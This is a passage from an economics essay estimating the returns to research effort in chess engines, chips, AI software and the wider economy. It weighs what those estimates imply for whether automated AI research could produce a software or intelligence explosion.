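In 2024 Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record how much each update adds to its Elo rating, a score of playing strength. Doubling the engine's computing time adds about 99 points, so an update that adds 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the network developers use to try out proposed changes.

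Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Maximum likelihood estimation, which doesn't assume steady growth, gives 0.83.

The two methods disagree on chess engines because the engines were improving faster than growth in research could sustain. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year supports long-run efficiency growth of only 19% a year. In the fitted model, the rest of the 55% is temporary, but the ratio counts the full 55% as a return to research. The low λ of 0.39 adds to the problem because it makes growth approach its long-run rate slowly. At these values, closing half the distance takes about eight years, so a decade of data is too short for the ratio to be accurate. For the US economy, the two methods nearly agree.

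The chess data also provide stronger evidence that research has an effect. The p-value for λ = 0 is 0.004, compared with 0.13 for US TFP. But developers may run more tests when improvements look easy to find, and Erdil and colleagues couldn't correct for that.

The other four fields had only an average rate of progress available, so their estimates are Bayesian and use a single data point each. Effort is measured as the number of authors publishing on the subject. Satisfiability solvers look for values that make a long logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The table uses continuous compounding, and effort growth for these four fields is calculated from the published ratios.

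| Field | Efficiency growth, % a year | Effort growth, % a year | r from the ratio | r from the fuller method (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 55 | 23 | 2.4 | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) |
| Computer vision | 92 | 64 | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 76 | 46 | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Satisfiability solvers | 35 | 8 | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming | 11 | 7 | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
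| US economy, TFP | 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.27 | 0.25 (0.16–0.34) |

In the four single-trend fields, the fuller method mostly gives estimates close to the ratio. This is weak confirmation because the prior treats steady exponential growth as typical, and one data point can't show whether a field was growing that way. The figure for satisfiability solvers is also uncertain because its two-year doubling time was never measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, which was doubling every two years.

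Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives chess the most weight because its data are best. It also warns that some of the other figures measure the wrong kind of efficiency. A software feedback loop depends on how much computing a trained AI system needs to run, but the computer vision figure measures the computing needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs.

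### Newer estimates for AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the single-trend method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their estimate of r is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, according to the comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Their figure for computer vision is 1.26.

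They also made a separate calculation for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. In natural-log units, staff grew by 0.85 a year, computing by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1, which is a tripling. They put computing's share of research spending at about two thirds, so

r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is half the figure based on papers, for the same technology. Ho and Whitfill consider both measures of effort flawed. Counting language-model papers misses ideas from other branches of AI, and counting OpenAI's resources misses academic research. Their measure of output is no better, because they had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of such data. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better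 training data, and another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They assume that the efficiency of training algorithms triples each year and that research inputs do too. The calibration is rough, they give no margin of error, and other estimates of progress that they list would change r a great deal. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, as one study found for small models, r would be 0.37. If it grew tenfold, as another estimate suggests, r would be 2.1.

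Laboratories could narrow this range by publishing how much computing they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Spending on running AI may already be large enough to affect the estimate. If running AI took 5% of a research budget and grew 100-fold in six months, as OpenAI reported for internal coding, r would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

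The same paper uses r to judge whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so if r is 1, each point must raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity rose fourfold after the company's models had improved by about 16 points. That is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger. But a higher r would lower the threshold. At Ho and Whitfill's 1.89, it would be about 8%, and the reported gain would be just enough.

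The newest estimate of r is 1.07, from *Efficiency vs Capability* (October 2026), with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. It comes closest to measuring the right kind of efficiency, because it relies mainly on how fast the computing needed to run AI at a fixed score on a science test has fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability* averages that rate with three estimates of progress in training efficiency, then divides by the growth of laboratory staff. The four estimates of progress range from 9% to 117% a year, and using each alone would give values of r from 0.10 to 1.36. In the paper's simulations, this disagreement accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

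### Growth from a small base

The youth of computing fields probably doesn't explain their high figures. A new field starts with few researchers, so their number can grow very fast. Effort growth is the denominator of r, so this should make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill point out that their estimate would rise if they included academic researchers, whose numbers grow more slowly than those of laboratory researchers.

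A young field can still have a misleadingly high r if its early improvements are unusually easy, as they were in chess. If the ratio overstates r as much for computer vision as for chess, computer vision's true r is about 0.5.

The older fields help test this. Research on linear programming and satisfiability solvers grew by only 7–8% a year, not much faster than American research as a whole. The estimate of r for satisfiability solvers is high but depends on the borrowed doubling time, and the estimate for linear programming is so uncertain that it could equal the economy's. Chips provide much better evidence, because their density grew at a steady rate for more than forty years. A burst of easy early gains can't explain an r of 5 over that long a period.

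### Borrowed ideas and computing power

The figures for narrow fields also leave out research that those fields borrow from elsewhere. The biggest jump in Stockfish's efficiency came in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, a technique from outside chess programming. Language models use "residual connections", which carry information past some of a network's layers and came largely from work on computer vision.

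Whether borrowing raises or lowers the estimate of r depends on how fast the outside research grows, as with research in other countries. No plausible growth rate would close the gap for chips, because lowering their r to 0.3 would require the relevant research to have grown by more than 100% a year for four decades, instead of about 7%.

Computing power from outside the field is a better explanation for software. Researchers need computers to test new algorithms, and AI laboratories' computing power has grown even faster than their staff. The OpenAI figures show how much this affects the result.

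| Treatment of computing | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Ignore it and count only staff | 1.29 |
| Count both, with both growing | 0.96 |
| Count both, but hold computing fixed | 0.32 |

The last row multiplies 0.96 by the one-third share of spending that goes to staff. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to all their estimates and find that the central values fall below 1. The correction assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing computers, but Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on this point.

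The 0.32 matches the economy-wide r only by coincidence. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort also includes spending on equipment, so the 0.96 is the fairer comparison. By that figure, software's r is still about three times the economy's.

Hardware growth may also have made good algorithms easier to find. Davidson, who co-developed the multi-sector growth model, argues that each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy improvements, and that these would run out if hardware stopped growing. OpenAI, holding performance fixed, estimated that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI estimated 9 months. Using the slower rate would lower the ratio for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.8.

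Gundlach and colleagues, whose results *Efficiency vs Capability* uses, found a more extreme pattern in language models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain that didn't depend on scale. The 9% a year above and the r of 0.10 come from that 2.6-fold gain. This r is probably too pessimistic for a future with fixed hardware. As Cunningham and colleagues note, laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for different algorithms.

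### Sectors that research hardly reaches

The economy-wide figure might instead be low because it includes many activities that research barely improves. Suppose computing makes up 3% of output and its TFP grows by 16% a year, while TFP in the other 97% grows by 0.9%. Economy-wide TFP then grows by about 1.35%. If research effort grows by 5% a year in both parts, r is 3.2 in computing, 0.18 elsewhere and 0.27 overall. A very productive field can therefore have little effect on the economy-wide figure while it is a small part of the economy.

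Averaging explains how the figures can differ so much, but it doesn't show that research works equally well wherever people apply it. For r to be 1 in the part of the economy that research reaches, the other 73% or so would need to have no TFP growth. Agriculture is evidence that r varies even where research is applied. Research clearly reaches farms, and their output is easy to measure, yet the β values for farm TFP imply an r of only 0.3 to 0.45, and the r for corn yields is lower still, at 0.14 to 0.22.

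Computing therefore seems to be a real exception, although measuring chip progress by transistor counts exaggerates the difference. Using the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity instead lowers r for chips from 5 to between 2.5 and 3.3, still roughly ten times the national figure.

### Which figure a forecaster should use

The aggregate r is the right one for forecasting national income when research expands across the whole economy. With research effort growing by 5% a year, a software r of 1 would predict TFP growth of 5%, more than three times the postwar average. The aggregate figure already allows for the slow spread of ideas and the small share of output that comes from computing.

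A forecast of progress in AI software on a fixed stock of chips needs the software figure. That figure should measure how much computing it takes to run AI, while holding fixed the computing used for experiments. No published estimate does both well. The available figures suggest an r of about 1 if computing grows along with staff, and perhaps a third of that if it doesn't, so they give only weak support to an explosion from software alone.

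Forecasting how automated AI research would affect the whole economy requires both the economy-wide figure and the figures for software and chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone, of 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips. These odds are judgements, but they follow the same pattern as the estimates, in which hardware looks stronger than software. Davidson and colleagues' multi-sector formula combines such loops.

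That approach risks counting some progress twice, because national TFP growth already includes gains from computing. In the example above, removing computing lowers r for the rest of the economy from 0.27 to 0.18. A similar reduction would barely change the multi-sector threshold, which depends mostly on hardware, but it would matter much more in a forecast where AI automates only general research.

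## Judging whether estimates from human research hold for AI

The estimates of r, including those for software, are based on research done almost entirely by people. Forecasts of automated research apply them to AI by adding AI researchers to the same total of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that every research input interacts with existing technology in the same way, which lets them use data on human researchers to predict what AI researchers would achieve. How reasonable this assumption is depends on the parameter.

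### Whether φ describes the ideas or the people

The argument for keeping the same φ is that φ describes the supply of undiscovered ideas, and each discovery can be made only once, whoever makes it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples from AI research. Developers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, so automated researchers can't make those gains again.

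But φ also reflects human limits, such as the growing burden of knowledge each researcher has to learn. A laboratory can train an AI model once and copy it, and one model can know many fields. If that burden accounts for part of β, AI should have a lower β than people.

Nobody has measured how much of β comes from human limits, but we can calculate how much would have to for the forecast to change. If machines do all the research and people still produce the goods, growth explodes when β is below about 1.7, assuming λ = 1 and a labour share of 0.6. To bring β down to 1.7 from Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1, human limits would have to account for 1.4, or nearly half. They would have to account for only 0.7 if we start from the estimate of 2.4, which allows for researchers' falling ability. The 2.4 estimate is the better starting point for AI, because copies of a model don't become less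 able as their number grows.

AI may also struggle more than people do as research moves into areas with little data, because it learns from existing data.

### More people, more copies or faster copies

People who join a laboratory bring different training and hunches. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge and may all try the same approach unless someone gives them different tasks. That would make λ lower for AI than for people. But copies can also read one another's results immediately and divide up the work more systematically, which would make λ higher.

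The available evidence is about scientists who use AI, not AI systems doing research together. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which AI users published 3.02 times as many papers as other scientists, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports the same figures, along with a 22% fall in engagement between scientists. But a shared tool can also lead researchers to work on a wider range of topics. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown. None of these figures is an estimate of λ, and the scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive.

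Bazzichi and colleagues also model how competition affects which ideas firms pursue. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps rivals replace a new product sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore aim for smaller improvements. Growth can still rise, because the improvements come more often.

Speed is where AI differs most clearly from a larger human workforce. If N researchers all work s times as fast as before, and nothing else slows them down, then

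dA/dt = s·θ·A^φ·N^λ

With λ = 0.2, ten times as many researchers produce only 1.6 times as many ideas a year. If the same number of researchers instead work ten times as fast, they produce ten times as many ideas a year, because each can build on earlier results sooner and the number working at once doesn't increase.

In the software feedback loop, a laboratory can use better software to run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, in which case progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1. If it instead runs the same number of copies faster, progress accelerates if 1/β is above 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the two ratios are 0.63 and 1.25, so progress accelerates only if the copies run faster. But experiments would have to speed up too, because if a training run still takes a month, researchers who think ten times as fast will spend most of that month waiting.

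### What counts as one unit of AI research

Studies of human research measure effort by headcount or by spending divided by wages. For AI, possible measures include the number of copies, the computing power used to run them, their cost, and the human hours they replace. These measures can grow at very different rates, so r depends on which one is used.

Converting all research effort into "researcher-equivalents" assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to assuming that millions of copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong researcher.

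Cunningham and colleagues account for the quality of AI labour by writing it as K·C^γ, where K is the computing power used to run AI and C is its capability. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3 when C is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point on the index then increases AI labour as much as 16% to 35% more computing power would. The roughly 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained would have the same effect as multiplying computing power by anywhere from 11 to 120. Estimates of growth in AI effort could therefore vary widely with γ, which they warn comes from two outdated studies of different tasks.

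METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes comparing people and AI agents by what they achieve with the same budget. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people are better value than AI. If there is such a budget, the number of human hours that an hour of AI work is worth depends on how much work the AI has already done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study covers only AI working alone, whereas researchers usually work with AI.

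### Cheaper AI labour and AI that can do more

Tadepalli's own model avoids a single exchange rate by separating efficiency (how much research AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress accelerates in the long run only if both of these ratios are above 1:

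efficiency return = (growth of efficiency)/(growth of research effort)

capability return = (rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks)/((1 − ε)·(growth of research effort))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 in the model. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. A laboratory whose chips can run 1,000 AI researchers would still have only 1,000 after automating almost every task. A fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth when φ is below 1.

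The efficiency return is the estimate of 1.07 already discussed. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and in the calibration, 46% of that growth comes from better software rather than more computing power. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures imply that better software alone reduces the human-only share by about two thirds a year. With ε at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

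Both returns are very uncertain. The 95% range for capability is 0.60 to 8.22, and both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

A different set of tasks could change the capability estimate, since METR's test consists of software and research tasks whose results are easy to check. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI could still be poor at choosing what to study.

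The calibration also doesn't test whether estimates from human research hold for AI. People still did nearly all the research during the years it covers, so it measures research effort by the growth of laboratory staff. It then applies the returns from those years to AI labour. The model corrects the assumption that more AI labour can always make up for missing abilities, but it still assumes that λ and β are the same for AI and people.

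### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, question whether an AI model has a constant return to effort at all. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but the AI can reach only those below a certain height. If h is the share within the AI's reach, then

share of apples left = h·e^(−a·x_H − b·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−a·x_H)

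where x_H and x_A are spending on people and AI, and a and b are how quickly each finds apples.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, and the AI can reach 60 of them. With a given budget, the AI finds 90% of the remaining improvements it can reach, while people find 40% of all remaining improvements. The table shows how many each would find working alone.

| Budgets spent | Found by people | Found by AI |
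|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54 |
| 2 | 64 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 59.9 |

The AI is ahead after using one budget but behind after using two. An economist who saw only the first row would conclude that the AI was the better researcher and that doubling its budget would help a lot.

Cunningham and Shetty connect this model to the idea production function by making A depend on the share of apples left. With β = 1, doubling the total spent on people doubles A. In the example, doubling the AI's budget raises A by only 16%, and further spending adds almost nothing. So in this model r is constant for people, while the return to spending on any one AI model falls towards zero.

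The examples from early 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by about 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI-assisted patches each saved around 1%, while Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that an agent in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of a professional's work, and running the agent twice wouldn't double that.

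New AI systems can make improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so progress would come in jumps. The process sustains itself if there are enough improvements just beyond the current AI's ability, because making them enables the next AI to make even more. We can't tell from an average β for past human research how many improvements there are at that level of difficulty. AI's returns would fall more slowly than the model implies, because human discoveries can bring new improvements within AI's ability, and AI speeds up the people it works with.

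### AI as a search tool

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a tool that makes scientists more productive. They describe research as a search through an enormous number of possible combinations, where AI predicts which are worth trying. Their equation is dA/dt = ω·A·S, where S is the number of scientists and ω is the product of productivity at four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing a candidate solution and testing it.

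A team looking for a molecule that binds to a faulty protein needs 100 tests on average if each proposed molecule has a 1% chance of working. An AI that raises the chance to 10% cuts this to 10 tests and makes the team ten times as productive. But no AI can raise the chance above 100%, so better design can save at most 99 of the 100 tests. Further gains would have to come from the other stages.

The benefit also varies by field. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says AI suits problems with a search space too large to check exhaustively, a clear measure of success, and plenty of real or simulated data. Predicting protein structure meets all three conditions, but much of science doesn't.

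In the notation used here, a better search tool raises θ and leaves r unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues would regard a doubling of long-run growth from 2% to 4% as transformational. Doubling ω has that effect in their equation because they set φ to 1, as Romer did. With a β of 3.1, doubling ω would double growth only at first, and A would end up about 25% higher than it would have been otherwise.

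Agrawal and his coauthors expect human judgment to remain hard for AI to match for about ten years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers what happens if a fixed fraction of every project needs human judgment. Better AI then reduces the human hours per project, but total human hours still grow in proportion to the amount of research. If the fraction is 10%, for example, the same people can complete at most ten times as many projects. This limit disappears only if the fraction keeps shrinking, and Tadepalli's capability return measures that shrinkage. Agrawal and his coauthors also report that AI scores on one test of abstract puzzles rose from low single digits in 2025 to 54% by January 2026, close to the average person's 60%. AI may therefore match some kinds of human judgment in less than ten years.

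### Far outside the range of the data

Economists fitted the idea production function to data in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year. US effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP roughly tripled. Forecasts of automated research apply the same function to much larger increases. With r = 0.32, a millionfold rise in effort would eventually raise TFP about 83-fold, but the data don't cover an increase that large, so they can't show whether r would stay at 0.32.

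For instance, suppose technology has a ceiling at 100 times its 1930s level, and research productivity falls in proportion to the remaining distance. The ceiling would have lowered research productivity by only about 2% while TFP tripled. Economists could not have detected that extra 2%, because measured research productivity fell 41-fold over the same period. Yet the 83-fold rise would have taken TFP far above the ceiling.

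Chips are the best evidence that returns can stay steady over a long range. Their density rose more than 3-million-fold, though research effort on them rose only 18-fold.

Ord argues that the power law, in which a 1% rise in A always has the same percentage effect on progress, is a convenient choice among many possible ones. Progress might level off because of limits to a type of hardware, a type of algorithm, the available training data, or intelligence itself. Narrow fields can run out of improvements. For example, the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows as a power of their size, and computer scientists spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would mean that no research can lower it further. Andreas Maier describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an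 Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A whole economy has more room because new fields can replace exhausted ones, but human data can't show how long that would continue at a much faster pace.

Ord also shows that the time each round of feedback takes can prevent an explosion even when ideas are plentiful. In the usual equation, feedback is continuous, but a laboratory has to finish building one AI system before that system can help build the next. Output can become infinite in finite time only if this delay, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks to zero fast enough.

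Suppose computing speed doubles after two years, and AI researchers running on the faster computers then need half as long for each further doubling. The doublings take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed reaches 32 times its starting level after about 46 months and then grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year. That growth would still be extraordinary, but its rate would no longer be rising. Ord thinks some minimum time per doubling is very likely, so a long period of rising growth rates wouldn't show that an infinite explosion was coming.

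### If something other than ideas limits growth

More ideas might also do little for the economy. An Economic Innovation Group essay bases this argument on the work of Fort and colleagues, who found that American firms' patenting held up while their growth weakened in other ways. If a lack of ideas didn't cause the slowdown, adding many AI researchers may not end it. The essay suggests that the causes may include a slower spread of ideas between firms, slower growth in the number of workers, and large companies using political connections to avoid competition.

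The argument is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Suppose new ideas add 2 percentage points to annual growth while an unrelated problem subtracts 1, leaving growth of 1%. If AI doubles the contribution from ideas, growth rises to 3%, so AI adds the full 2 points. But if firms can only absorb enough new ideas each year to add 1 point to growth, doubling the supply adds nothing. The steady or strengthening link between firms' patents and their growth fits the first case better. But it is weaker evidence about whether ideas spread to other firms, and limited spread could still reduce what the economy gains from AI research.

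Slow adoption of discoveries matters mostly for forecasts of TFP. An AI laboratory can use its own discoveries immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to weaken a feedback loop inside the laboratory.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

In early 2026, AI seemed to be solving mainly the easiest open problems in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said AI had helped solve about fifty of the open problems that Paul Erdős left behind, and that about six hundred remained. He described AI as "knocking off the easiest of the problems" and thought the next big advance in the models might bring a few more within reach.

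By the autumn, AI was solving central problems. In October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other major conjectures. This proof and the matrix multiplication result show that AI can produce research of the highest quality, at least where a computer can check the answer, and they make it harder to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. In the apple-picking model, the AI's reach rose a great deal in less than a year.

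We still can't get a value for r from the proofs. Suppose AI solved 10 comparable problems last year and 100 this year. If the laboratory ran the same model with ten times the computing power, results rose in proportion to effort, which suggests a λ of 1. If it used a better model with the same computing power, we can't infer anything about λ from the increase. In reality both changed, and the laboratories haven't published a full record of the effort behind their successes and failures.

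The count of proofs has no natural scale either. A proof may settle a minor question or open up a field, so there is no obvious series for A. Estimating β would also require knowing whether an AI of the same ability needed more effort for later problems than for earlier ones. Even a good estimate of r for proofs might not apply to drugs or batteries, because mathematics needs no laboratories or clinical trials.

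### The data that would settle it

Estimating the returns for AI requires a record of AI research effort, changes in that effort that don't depend on how promising the research looks, and a measure of progress with a consistent scale. The NanoGPT speedrun already provides such a measure. Since May 2024, its contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes.

A laboratory could give the same AI model several versions of such a problem and vary the effort at random. The results below are invented to show how the calculation would work.

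| Starting efficiency | AI copies | Improvement in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4% |
| 1 | 200 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 100 | 2% |

Doubling the copies multiplies progress by 1.41, so λ is 0.5. Doubling the starting efficiency halves the percentage improvement, so β is 1 and r is 0.5. More runs, with 1,000 or 100,000 copies, would show whether λ stays constant outside the range of human data. The laboratory could also vary the copies' speed and their computing budget for experiments, and repeat the test with a newer model to separate the effect of more effort from that of better AI.

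The measured β would depend heavily on the choice of starting points. It would be much higher if AI had already found all the improvements within its reach than if people had done the earlier work. The experiment would therefore need starting points that people and AI had reached in different ways. It should also include teams of people working with AI, since Cunningham and colleagues want to know the returns to spending on all three kinds of labour.

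Small training problems may not represent research on the largest models, where each experiment costs far more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running randomised experiments inside the leading laboratories with AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper. A laboratory could estimate r on the research that matters most for the forecast by varying how much AI labour each team received and logging every attempt.
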